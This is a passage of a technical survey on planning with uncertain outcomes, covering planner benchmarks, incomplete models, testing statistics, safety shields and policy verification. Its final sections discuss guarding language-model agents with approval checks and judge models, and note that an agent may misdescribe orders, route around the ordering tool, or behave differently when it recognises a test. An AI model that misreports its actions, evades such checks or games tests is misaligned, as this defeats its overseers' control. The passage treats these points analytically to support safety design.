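| tireworld | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| tireworld-spiky | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| triangle-tireworld | 40 | 40 | 32 | 2 | 0.80 | 129.6 |
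| islands | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| zenotravel | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 2.32 | 1.05 |
| all | 213 | 213 | 204 | 162 | 0.50 | 24.1 |

PR2 was faster than FONDANT in six of the eight domains, although FONDANT is almost 50 times as fast by the averages in the last row. The averages differ so much because doors and triangle-tireworld account for about 99 per cent of PR2's total time. On easy tasks, FONDANT spends most of its time on preparation, mainly on finding facts that can't be true together. After 0.2 seconds, PR2 had solved 139 tasks and FONDANT 92, but after just over 0.4 seconds FONDANT had solved more.

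FONDANT is built for strong planning, while PR2 was designed for strong-cyclic plans. Aminof and colleagues ran PR2 in a mode for strong plans that makes up to five attempts, each with a higher limit than the last on what they call the plan's width. PR2 found strong-cyclic plans for all 40 triangle-tireworld tasks in the 2024 tests, but strong plans for only 32 of them in the 2026 tests. Different computers and time limits may explain part of the gap, so the two results don't isolate the effect of requiring the stronger guarantee.

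Many of the test tasks are too small to show a difference between the two planners, so Aminof and colleagues also built larger ones. PR2 was still faster on medium-sized versions of the miner domain, but on larger versions its running time rose steeply while FONDANT's stayed in the tens of seconds. In zenotravel, a domain about air travel, both planners needed tens to hundreds of seconds for tasks with more than about twenty cities. With 36 cities, PR2 failed to find a plan in its five attempts, while FONDANT found one.

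They also compared FONDANT with BeSyftP, a program that computes best-effort policies. FONDANT answered 46 of BeSyftP's 47 published test tasks within the limits, and BeSyftP answered 34. On those 34, the two always agreed on whether the agent could guarantee success, could succeed but not guarantee it, or had no chance. FONDANT needed 0.3 seconds on average and BeSyftP needed 75. BeSyftP also accepts temporal goals, which FONDANT doesn't, so some of the extra time may come from handling a wider class of tasks.

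### Two domains with outcomes removed

Aminof and colleagues modified two of the eight domains for all three planners. In the original zenotravel, actions can fail and change nothing, and no task has a strong plan. In the original tireworld, changing a tyre can fail, and only 3 of the 15 tasks have a strong plan. With these failures removed, strong plans existed for all 15 zenotravel tasks and 12 of the tireworld tasks. Aminof and colleagues believe that FOND-SAT's inventors had made the same changes.

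The comparison is still fair after the change, since every planner was run on the same tasks. Without the two domains, FONDANT would have solved all 186 tasks, PR2 177 and FOND-SAT 145, so the ranking doesn't depend on those domains.

The alteration matters more for what the plans guarantee. A strong plan for the altered tireworld is guaranteed to work only if every tyre change succeeds the first time. If one fails, the car is in a situation that the model excludes. Similarly, if the robot's model left out the outcome in which a push leaves the door shut, "walk, push, cross" would become a strong plan, but the door would still sometimes stay shut.

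The strong guarantee is demanding. In the original versions of these two domains, 24 of 30 tasks had no strong plan because an ordinary action could fail. A modeller can then look for a strong-cyclic plan or limit the number of faults. Deleting the failure from the model is justified only if it can't happen or if someone else will deal with it.

### What a planner proves when it finds no plan

Nine of the 222 tasks have no strong plan even after the changes. On these, the three planners gave answers of very different value:

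- FONDANT stopped within 3.8 seconds on every one and returned a certificate that no strong plan exists.
- PR2 ran out of time on four. On the other five, it proved only that no strong plan exists up to the largest width it had tried.
- FOND-SAT ran out of time on all nine. Before that, it can only have ruled out controllers up to a certain size.

PR2 can determine whether a strong-cyclic plan exists. Muise and colleagues sketch a proof that it eventually finds one if there is one, and it correctly reported failure on ten tasks that had none. They left those ten tasks out of their comparison with other planners because some of those planners failed on them in unpredictable ways.

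A proof about an algorithm doesn't protect against errors in the program that implements it. PRP wrongly reported that the three simplest tasks in the doors domain had no solution, and Muise and colleagues traced this to a bug. If much depends on whether a task really has no solution, it is worth having a certificate that a separate program can check, or at least a second planner that works differently.

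Both comparisons contain few unsolvable tasks, so they mainly measure how fast planners find a guarantee that exists. There is much less evidence about how planners perform when no guarantee exists.

### Which planner to choose

The right choice depends first on the guarantee and then on the size of the task:

- If the task has at most a few million states, a program can list them all and apply the backward method directly. This settles whether a plan exists.
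- For a strong plan on a larger task, start PR2 and FONDANT together. PR2 often answers first on easy tasks, and FONDANT copes better with hard ones and can prove that there is no plan.
- For a strong-cyclic plan, use PR2. FONDANT doesn't look for these.
- If the controller has to be as small as possible, or if only some actions are fair, try FOND-SAT. It works best when a few dozen nodes are enough.
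- If no strong plan exists and the agent has to act anyway, FONDANT returns a best-effort policy. BeSyftP is the better fit if the goal concerns the order of events.
- Without observation, T0 suits tasks of low width, and a BDD planner such as CMBP suits tasks in which many facts change unpredictably.
- With partial observation, MBP can find a strong plan or prove that there is none, but only fairly small or regular tasks are likely to be within its reach.

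## When the list of outcomes is incomplete

Every guarantee described so far covers only the outcomes listed in the model. If an action has some other result, the agent may reach a state where the plan has no instruction, or where the instruction no longer works.

Suppose the porter is away. Each push opens the door with probability 0.2, leaves it shut with probability 0.798, and jams it for good with probability 0.002. The model lists only the first two outcomes. The robot keeps pushing until the door opens or jams, so the chance that it jams first is 0.002/(0.2 + 0.002), or about 0.99 per cent. This is about ten times the chance that the stairs break the robot, which is 1 in 1,000 per run.

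| Policy | Guarantee under the model | Runs without a delivery | Robot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| pushing | strong-cyclic | 0.99% | intact, but stuck at a jammed door |
| stairs | weak | 0.1% | broken |

The policy with the stronger guarantee fails about ten times as often. An owner might still prefer it because the robot survives those failures. That is reasonable if losing both the robot and the delivery is more than about ten times as bad as losing the delivery alone.

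Loops make this problem worse. If each action has an unlisted result with probability at most ε, the chance of one occurring during a run is at most ε times the average number of actions. The pushing policy needs five pushes on average, and only the pushes carry this risk, so the limit is 5 × 0.002, or 1 per cent, almost exactly the true figure. A strong plan has a maximum number of actions, which limits this risk, but the average for a strong-cyclic plan can be very large.

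### Why complete lists are hard to write

To cross a river in a rowboat, one needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. A modeller can list many such conditions, but somebody can always think of another. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy calls this the qualification problem. He imagines giving an annoying solver the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who must all cross a river in a boat for two. The solver proposes using a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When he hears the intended answer, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

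McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for assuming that nothing prevents an action except what follows from the known facts. A new fact, such as that the boat leaks, can overturn a conclusion reached this way, which cannot happen with a mathematical proof. McCarthy remarks that the assumption is a convention in puzzles but only a conjecture in life. Treating an action's list of outcomes as complete is a similar conjecture, and the proof that a plan is strong depends on it.

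McCarthy doubts that probabilities would solve the problem, because people usually settle on an interpretation without sea monsters before they consider such possibilities. The 0.99 per cent figure has the same weakness, since one can calculate it only after thinking of the jam.

Exogenous events, which happen without any action by the agent, also lengthen the list of outcomes, because the modeller must add each event to the outcomes of every action during which it might occur.

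Abstraction hides outcomes in another way. After a jam, the robot still sees a shut door, which the model lists as a possible result of "push". But the model has no variable for the door's condition.

### What happens when the modeller lists everything

Suppose the modeller adds the jam, and the robot has no way back from the door. The jammed door is then a dead end, which rules out "push" just as the fall rules out the stairs. The robot therefore has no strong-cyclic plan in the more accurate model.

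The porter helps only until we consider more possible failures, such as his being ill or a wheel breaking on the way to him. If every action has at least one outcome that leads to a dead end, neither a strong nor a strong-cyclic plan exists unless the agent starts at the goal, because its first action may already lead to a dead end. Conversely, strong plans appeared in the altered benchmarks once the failures were removed.

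Because the model has no probabilities, listing a meteorite strike that hits the corridor once in a billion years is enough to rule out "walk". In practice, modellers leave out outcomes they consider too unlikely, so the method still depends on their rough judgement of probability when they write the list.

### The dispute over universal plans

A policy can survive some unlisted outcomes if it covers more states than the agent should ever need. If somebody carries a robot to another floor, for example, the instructions that a backward planner produced for that floor become useful, though they would normally be wasted effort. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) describes universal plans, which have a reaction for every anticipated situation and are meant to cope even with sabotage. In one example, a baby wanders among a robot's blocks and knocks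 them over.

In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg objected to the size of such plans with a counting argument like the one that shows why most sets of states have no small BDD. With n yes-or-no sensors and one yes-or-no decision in each situation, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans, but at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ different circuits with g logic gates. By these counts, a typical plan needs about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 20 million with 30.

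Ginsberg also doubted that anyone could work out all the right reactions beforehand. If the baby keeps moving the first block while the agent fetches the second, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on details like whose baby it is, which a model of the blocks would probably omit.

Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary plans, whereas useful plans have structure. By the same counting argument, vision would be impossible. Ginsberg had suggested that stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake" was too hard for a universal plan, so Chapman wrote a program, Blockhead, that copies any stack it is shown. It solved a problem with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, using a decision circuit of 152 gates.

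Blockhead keeps track of only a few marked points in the scene. To clear a block, for example, it moves whatever is on top to the table without identifying it. The markers also serve as a small memory, which Ginsberg's definition doesn't allow. Blockhead's visual system took its information directly from the simulated blocks instead of from an image, which weakens the demonstration. Chapman also conceded that Pengi, a more ambitious program built on the same principles, could not recognize certain kinds of novel situation.

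*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended stored reactions as a way of using more memory to save time. Ginsberg (1989) found some common ground in his closing reply, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*. He distinguished plans that prescribe an action in every situation from those that store earlier planning results for only some situations.

Jonsson and Backstrom later proved, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, that universal plans can't always be both compact and quick to consult if they have to reach the goal whenever it is reachable. The proof assumes that the "polynomial hierarchy" of complexity classes doesn't collapse, which most researchers believe. The result holds even if every action has a single outcome and at most two preconditions. Either compactness or speed is easy to achieve alone. An enormous table can be quick to consult, and a planner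 that starts afresh at every step needs little memory but may take a long time.

Ginsberg's more modest conclusion is consistent with this and is the useful one when the list of outcomes is incomplete. He accepted that an agent may be able to plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies. In the others, it has to plan again or remain limited by its designers' earlier decisions.

### Planning for several possible models

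A modeller who can't complete a description may still know where the gaps are. In *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, Garland and Lesh (2002) let the modeller mark which actions are incompletely specified, so that an agent can choose a plan that relies less on unstated assumptions. According to *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), this was the first planning approach to allow such annotations.

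Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, aimed to find plans that are robust to gaps in the model. Annotations can mark the possible preconditions and effects of actions. Each way of deciding which of them are real produces one complete model, called a completion. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal.

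Suppose the porter is back. The modeller thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the porter opens the door only for robots with a badge. Independently, there is a 10 per cent chance that crossing spoils an uncovered sample. The robot can fetch a badge and cover the sample before it leaves lab L.

| Plan | Neither gap real (63%) | Only badge needed (27%) | Only cover needed (7%) | Both needed (3%) | Robustness |
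|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk, porter, cross | works | fails | fails | fails | 63% |
| badge, walk, porter, cross | works | works | fails | fails | 90% |
| badge, cover, walk, porter, cross | works | works | works | works | 100% |

With K annotations there are up to 2ᴷ completions, so checking each one becomes impractical as K grows. Nguyen and colleagues instead translate the task into conformant probabilistic planning, which looks for a fixed sequence of actions that is likely enough to succeed. They report promising results with the planner Probabilistic-FF. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) uses a similar translation for models that lack whole facts. It generates candidate models, gives each a weight and a hidden fact that marks it as the true one, and looks for the plan most likely to succeed across all of them. In its packing example, a missing fact may apply to neither,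 either or both of two items, which gives four possibilities.

A hidden fact keeps its value throughout the run. This was a drawback when T0 used a hidden fact to represent an uncertain outcome, but it suits a gap in the modeller's knowledge, because if the porter requires a badge, he requires it every time. If the modeller instead listed "door stays shut" as a second outcome of "porter", the planner could return a strong-cyclic plan that keeps asking the porter forever without a badge.

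Robust planning accounts only for gaps that somebody has marked. If nobody suspects that the door can jam, none of the completions includes that possibility, and a plan with 100 per cent robustness may still fail.

### Learning the missing outcomes

Weber (2011) lists four responses to incomplete knowledge of actions: an agent can ignore the gaps, plan around them, ask an expert, or learn by trial and error. Weber's agent, Goalie, combines planning with learning. Its planner, DeFault, works out explanations of how a plan might fail, which Goalie uses to diagnose past and future failures. Goalie also monitors the state as it acts and learns the preconditions and effects of its actions. It failed and replanned less often when it reasoned about the gaps than when it ignored them.

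A modeller can find unsuspected outcomes by recording the state before and after each action and adding every new result to the list. Rare outcomes may appear only after many trials. If a push jams the door with probability 0.002, the modeller needs to record about 1,500 pushes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one jam.

After n pushes without a jam, one can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a jam per push is below about 3/n. The pushing policy fails no more often than the stairs only if that chance is at most about 0.0002. Showing this takes about 15,000 pushes without a jam, on doors like the one the robot will use. The records may also omit the worst outcomes, because a robot that breaks may never report what happened.

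### Noticing that something is wrong

Monitoring execution and replanning works well if an unlisted outcome is visible and leaves the agent able to continue. It doesn't detect the jam, because a door that stays shut never contradicts the model. Only the long series of failures is suspicious, so the agent has to take its earlier observations into account. Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Continuous Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, extended their method to use both past and current sensor readings when evaluating plans during execution.

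Suppose the robot can walk back from the door, and its owner tells it to give up after 20 pushes and take the stairs. It then takes the stairs in about 2.1 per cent of runs, roughly half of them because the door is jammed and half because a working door didn't open in 20 pushes. The robot breaks in one in 1,000 of those runs, so the sample fails to arrive in about one run in 48,000, compared with one in 1,000 for the stairs policy and one in 101 for the pushing policy.

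The owner only needs to suspect that pushing might stop working to choose this plan, even without knowing about the jam. A strong-cyclic planner would reject the plan because, under the model, the stairs can fail but the pushing policy can't.

### Auditing a model before relying on its guarantee

1. List the actions that the plan uses and estimate how often it takes each one in an average run. Start with the actions inside loops.

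2. For each action, look for conditions that nobody wrote down, events that might happen at the same time, and states in the model that cover situations requiring different actions. The people who operate and repair the equipment often know of failures that its designers don't.

3. Add each new outcome to the model and plan again. If the planner still finds a plan with the required guarantee, keep the addition. If it doesn't, the guarantee depends on that outcome never happening. Write this down as an assumption next to the plan.

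4. Put an upper limit on the chance that each assumption fails. If n comparable trials produced no failure, 3/n is a reasonable limit. Multiply it by the number of times the plan takes the action, add up the results, and compare the total with the failure rate of plans that have a weaker guarantee.

5. If an unlisted outcome would be a disaster, prevent it by changing the equipment or removing the action. For the others, decide which observations would reveal the problem, set a limit on retries, and make sure the agent has another way to continue.

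6. Test the model against real cases that its author didn't use. The fact that a planner finds a plan is no evidence that the list of outcomes is complete, because leaving out a disastrous outcome never makes a plan harder to find. The same caution applies to a task description written by a language model, which may be perfectly well-formed and still omit the jam.

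## Comparing worst-case guarantees with the measured safety of learned agents

Many agents follow a policy that no planner computed. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The result is often a neural network that turns a description of the state into an action. Such a network comes with no proof, so designers usually make one of three weaker claims about it:

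- Expected cost: they assign a cost to each kind of harm and claim that the average cost per run is at most some number d.
- Failure probability: they claim that a run enters a bad state with probability at most ν.
- Observed rate: they report that k of n test runs failed.

A limit on expected cost can allow very different behaviour. Suppose a spilled sample costs 1 and a broken robot costs 1,000. A robot that spills a sample on every run then has an average cost of 1, and so does one that never spills anything but breaks once in 1,000 runs. A limit of d does cap the probability of serious harm, because at most a fraction d/c of runs can contain a failure that costs at least c.

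A strong plan, by contrast, fails in no run that the model allows, but its proof doesn't cover anything that the model leaves out.

### What a clean test shows

Let p be the chance that a run fails, and suppose that runs are independent. Then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p after n clean runs is the value for which such luck would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

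(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

This is the limit used earlier for pushes without a jam, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Suppose a robot has learned to take the stairs, and it breaks on them once in 1,000 runs.

| Test runs | Upper limit on p if all succeed | Chance that the stairs policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
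| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

The policy would break about ten robots over 10,000 deliveries, but an owner who first sees 1,000 runs without a breakage might well conclude that the stairs are safe.

If one of n runs fails, the upper limit on p rises to about 4.7/n, so showing that p is below one in 1,000 takes about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000. Retraining the policy after a failure resets the count, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. Repeating the test until no run fails is worse, because the stairs policy has a 75 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts of 1,000 runs each.

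The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the real ones, so even a thousand successful runs on dry stairs are poor evidence that an agent is safe on wet stairs.

Tests and proofs catch different mistakes. If the model leaves out the fact that the porter is missing one day in a hundred, the porter policy is still a strong plan, but tests spread over a year would almost certainly reveal the problem. But a run with 40 uncertain steps, each with two possible outcomes, can go in more than a trillion ways. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of these, whereas a proof covers them all.

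### When the worst case is the right standard

A failure rate measured under ordinary conditions means little if somebody can choose the conditions. Suppose the robot hands over its sample to anyone whose badge it recognizes, and it wrongly accepts one random forgery in 100,000. A test with 10,000 random forgeries has a 90 per cent chance of finding none that the robot accepts. But a thief with an identical robot at home can keep trying forgeries until one works and then use it every time, so the owner needs to know whether any forgery works.

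In other tasks, a worst-case guarantee is too strict. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, simulated an agent in a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. The agent had learned to collect reward without regard to safety, and it fell into the pit in 12.5 per cent of runs. They added a filter that blocks every action with any chance of leading to the pit. The agent never fell again, but the filter allowed only 2 per cent of its choices. The filter was just as strict when the permitted failure probability was 20 per cent, even though the agent already met that limit without it.

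### Filtering a learner's actions

A filter of this kind is called a shield. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one from a game between the agent and its environment:

1. Write the safety rule as an automaton that reads the run step by step.
2. Write a coarse model of the environment, called an abstraction. It needs to include only what matters for the rule, but it must allow everything the environment might really do.
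3. Combine the two into a game and remove every position from which the environment can force a violation. These positions are the unsafe region, and the remaining ones are the agent's winning region.
4. During execution, permit an action only if all its possible results lie in the winning region.

The paper's running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

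The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which would raise the level from 94 to 100. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. Between these limits the learner can choose freely. It has to learn which levels save energy, since the designer doesn't know how the heater's consumption depends on the level. The game has 602 positions, and computing the shield took less than a second.

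A shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from, or let the learner choose and replace any forbidden action with a permitted one. Replacement also works for a policy that nobody can retrain. However, a learner whose mistakes are always corrected may never stop proposing forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The guarantee holds from the first step of training, when a learner acts almost at random, and it doesn't depend on how the network works. The shield also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation.

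In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed into a wall and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the agent's score. Alshiekh and colleagues report that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all their experiments.

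The guarantee depends on the abstraction. If the environment behaves in a way the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won for the agent, because no strategy can guarantee safety against behaviour outside the model. In the real tank, a burst of 3 litres per second could add 9 litres in three seconds, so opening the valve at 93 litres would cause a flood. As with any avoidance task, a shielded robot may also stay safe by never delivering anything.

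### Shields that accept some risk

An owner who can tolerate a 5 per cent chance of failure might want a shield that keeps every policy within that limit and leaves unchanged every policy that already meets it. A worst-case shield does both when the limit is zero, but Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are some tasks where no shield can do both.

The proof amounts to an example in which a coin toss sends an agent to room 1 or room 2. In each room, the agent can take a reckless action, which always fails, or a careful one, which never does. The agent's owner accepts a failure probability of one half, so the agent may be reckless in one room but not in both.

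Suppose the agent is in room 1 and about to be reckless. The shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in room 2. If it blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable agent, one that is reckless only in room 1. If it permits the action, it has to block recklessness in room 2, which interferes with an agent that is reckless only there.

Whether a shield should allow an action can also depend on the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose an agent can choose to take a 10 per cent risk of failure at each of two steps, then faces an unavoidable 10 per cent risk at a third. Its total probability of failure is 19 per cent if it takes one optional risk and 27.1 per cent if it takes both. If the limit is 20 per cent, a shield should allow the second risk only if the agent declined the first. An older kind of shield, which blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than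 a set amount, can allow both because it evaluates each step separately.

Heck and colleagues instead start from the worst-case shield and add permissions one at a time. Each permission allows one choice after one history. Before adding a permission, the program computes the highest failure probability any policy could reach with this permission and all the earlier ones, and it rejects the permission if that probability exceeds the limit.

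The program can collect these permissions while the agent is working, but it must update the shield only between runs. If it updated during a run, it could permit recklessness in whichever of rooms 1 and 2 the agent was in. Each decision would look acceptable by itself, but the agent would always fail.

One test task is to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. Without a shield, an agent trained only for reward had a 47.9 per cent probability of failing. Each cell below gives the failure probability with a shield, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

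| Limit | Worst-case shield | Older shield, judging each step | Permissions added between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, about 100% | 1.0%, 79% |
| 5% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, about 100% | 4.7%, 84% |
| 20% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, about 100% | 6.2%, 87% |

The older shield had no effect in this task. The figures in the last column come from simulations, so they are slightly imprecise, but the limit is proven. The gain over the worst-case shield is modest here and much larger in the grid with the pit, where the new shield, with a limit of 20 per cent, let through 94 per cent of the agent's choices instead of 2 per cent.

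These shields need the probability of every outcome, which a FOND task doesn't contain. If the real chance of slipping is twice the modelled one, the agent may exceed the limit even if every outcome that occurs is in the model. A worst-case shield isn't affected by this error because it uses only the list of possible outcomes.

A designer can also use probabilities for some hazards in a task and worst-case assumptions for others. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automatically builds the model for a grid world and computes the shield once, before training. For a slippery cliff above lava, the tool uses the probability of slipping and a risk limit that the user sets. It assumes the worst possible behaviour from a pursuer who tries to catch the agent. The agent can then spend its training on the task instead of on learning to escape.

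### Proving that a network is safe

A shield changes what the agent does, but one can also leave the policy unchanged and try to prove that it never leads to a bad state. Listing every state the policy can reach is usually impossible, so verifiers group states together.

Suppose a robot's charge is a whole number from 0 to 100, and each move uses 1 or 2 units. The robot starts fully charged, and its charger always fills the battery completely. A network decides whether to move or recharge. It moves above 20 and recharges from 11 to 20. At 10 or below it behaves erratically, because it never met such states in training. To prove that the battery never runs flat, a verifier can use the condition "charge above 10" to form two groups of states:

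- Above 20, a move leaves at least 19.
- From 11 to 20, the network recharges.
- So the robot never leaves the group "above 10", and its charge never reaches 0.

Predicate abstraction groups states according to which predicates, or true-or-false conditions, hold in them. One group leads to another if the policy's action in at least one state of the first can lead to a state in the second. The abstraction therefore includes every run the policy can produce, though it may also include runs that can't happen. If no group containing a bad state is reachable, the policy is safe.

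The proof has to account for the network's choices, because a robot that was free to move at a charge of 11 could drop to 9 and eventually to 0. It also needs a suitable predicate. If the only predicate were "charge above 0", the first group would include a charge of 1, where the erratic network might move, and the verifier would raise a false alarm about a state that the robot never reaches.

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann developed this method for neural policies in planning tasks with uncertain outcomes. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) reports that it did better than predicate abstraction that ignores the policy and applied more widely than listing states one by one. The review also lists its limits: the verifier needs full access to the network and a formal model of the task, someone has to supply the predicates, and most of the optimizations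 work only for one common type of network.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends grouping states to networks that choose actions at random. For each group, it computes a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each action. It then follows the groups for a fixed number of steps, which gives a limit on the probability of failure within those steps.

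A check that leaves out the environment takes less computation. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) explains that this step-wise check only tests whether the network ever selects an unsafe action in a given set of states, so a general-purpose verifier for neural networks can do it. The check does not cover what happens afterwards. An agent might never accelerate within ten metres of a wall but still enter that range too fast to stop. The check is sufficient if "unsafe" covers every action that may lead into the unsafe region, but then somebody has to compute that region first.

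### Finding the decision that caused a failure

When a proof is infeasible, one can search for failures instead. Some failures are ones no policy could avoid, so Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, count a state as a bug only if another policy would do better from there. Jain and colleagues apply this idea to safety under uncertain outcomes, in three stages.

The first stage is fuzzing, a search for runs that end in a bad state. The program starts in a random initial state and follows the policy. When an action has several outcomes, it looks ahead along the policy's possible futures, estimates how close each one is to a bad state, and continues towards the closest. For example, if states with a position above 70 are bad, the estimate is the remaining distance to 70.

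Jain and colleagues ran five versions of this search 1,000 times on each task. Choosing outcomes with the estimate found many more unsafe runs than choosing them at random. Looking ahead without a limit worked best but took by far the most time. No version found an unsafe run in the block-stacking tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exist.

Such a search is designed to pick unlucky outcomes, some of which may be extremely rare in practice, so the share of unsafe runs is not the probability of failure.

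The second stage tests whether the failure was avoidable. For each state on the unsafe run, an algorithm such as TarjanSafe checks whether some other policy could have guaranteed safety from there, and if so, the state is a bug.

The third stage looks for faults. A fault is a decision that the policy makes in a safe state and that may lead to an unsafe one. Suppose the robot has learned to walk to the door, push it open and hurry through, and on one run it trips and spills the sample. Where it went wrong depends on the door:

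| | Door stays open | Door swings shut too fast for normal crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | L, D and O | L only |
| Fault | "hurry" in O | "walk" in L |
| Safe alternative | cross at normal speed | wait in L |

With the fast door, the robot has no safe policy once it has left the lab, so the mistake occurs two steps before the spill, not when the robot hurries.

Jain and colleagues also ask how much of the policy would have to change. They call a state r-safe if an alternative policy can guarantee safety while departing from the learned one at most r times in any run. One changed decision is enough with the slow door, but with the fast door the robot has to decide to wait again at every step, so no finite r is enough. They expected that limiting r would make bugs easier to confirm, but doing so found fewer bugs and was no faster. Proving that a state is not r-safe did take less computation.

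In the experiments, the program classified almost every state as safe or unsafe in a fraction of a second. It found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the unsafe runs, and in nearly all of those it found exactly one. A run from a safe state to a bad one must enter the unsafe region at some point, and the decision that takes it there is a fault. So in the other 14 per cent, either the start must already have been unsafe or the analysis must have run out of time or memory.

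For most tasks, Jain and colleagues deliberately chose the best policy that was not safe, and they analysed only runs that had ended badly, so the 86 per cent figure does not measure how often learned policies fail. The method identifies a specific decision that a designer can change, retrain or block with a shield.

Some test methods need less information. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, compare a policy with other versions from its own training. If another version does better from some state, that state counts as a bug, so the task doesn't have to be solved separately. So far they have applied this method only to tasks without uncertain outcomes.

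The testing program MDPFuzz (Pang and colleagues, 2022) needs no model of the task. It varies the starting situation and keeps the variants that lower the policy's reward or lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious errors in the original code and rewrote it. On seven tasks, a simpler version that ignored unfamiliarity usually found more failures than the full version. Finding few failures may therefore mean either that the policy is good or that the search method is poor.

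### Agents built on language models

A language model can also act as an agent, for instance by browsing shops and placing orders. Its network is far too large for the proofs above, and nobody has a table of its states. Designers can still use formal methods around it in two main ways.

One approach is to let a planner choose the actions and use the learned model only to describe the situation. The robot with a vision-language model in the section on planning without observation works this way. People can then inspect the planner's reasoning, but if the model's description is wrong, the plan will be correct for that description and may not work in the real situation.

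The other approach is to put a rule check between the agent and its tools. Suppose the agent may not place an order until a person has approved it. An automaton with two states, "not approved" and "approved", can enforce this rule if it returns to "not approved" after every order. Such a check is a small shield that guarantees no call to the ordering tool goes through without approval, whatever text the model produces.

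The guarantee does not prevent the agent from describing an order wrongly when it asks for approval. It also does not cover purchases that never pass through the ordering tool, such as when the agent clicks on a free trial that turns into a paid subscription a month later.

Better rules help, but it is hard to list every action and its possible outcomes in an open-ended environment. "Click" can have as many outcomes as there are web pages, and the same button may do something different tomorrow. If the agent can write and run programs, a single permitted action can include thousands of others. A designer can make the list manageable by offering only a few narrow tools, such as "search", "add to cart" and "request approval", but the agent can then do less.

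Some designers may use a second language model to judge whether an action is acceptable, but this replaces the guarantee with another error rate. Suppose the agent attempts a harmful action in one run out of 100, and the judge misses one such action in 50. If the errors are independent, one run in 5,000 causes harm. If the same misleading web page causes both errors, the rate could be as high as one in 100.

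### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to powerful AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model. In a FOND task, the world model would be the list of outcomes, the specification would be the set of bad states, and the verifier would be the planner. The proposal also allows guarantees that limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

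The case for proving safety is strongest for rare disasters, which are hard to rule out by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a disaster happens less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without one, under realistic conditions, and a system that can recognize a test may behave differently during it. A proof doesn't need these runs, and other people can check it.

Critics doubt that anybody can supply the world model and the specification for the harms that matter most. A world model that covers manipulation or the misuse of biology would have to predict how people and living cells respond, and the specification would have to define harm without loopholes. Even a flawless proof could rest on a model that differs from the real world in some important respect, much as the water tank's shield fails if the pipe delivers more water than the abstraction allows.

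Supporters can answer that a cautious model can allow for a wide range of possibilities instead of predicting what will happen. That works as long as some useful action is safe under all of them. Otherwise the agent may be left with few choices, as in the grid with the pit, where the shield kept the agent safe by blocking 98 per cent of its choices. The proposal therefore looks most promising for systems with a narrow job and well-understood surroundings. An engineer can write down the physics of a water tank and a rule against flooding it, but it isn't clear how anyone would write down the equivalent for an assistant that answers email from strangers.
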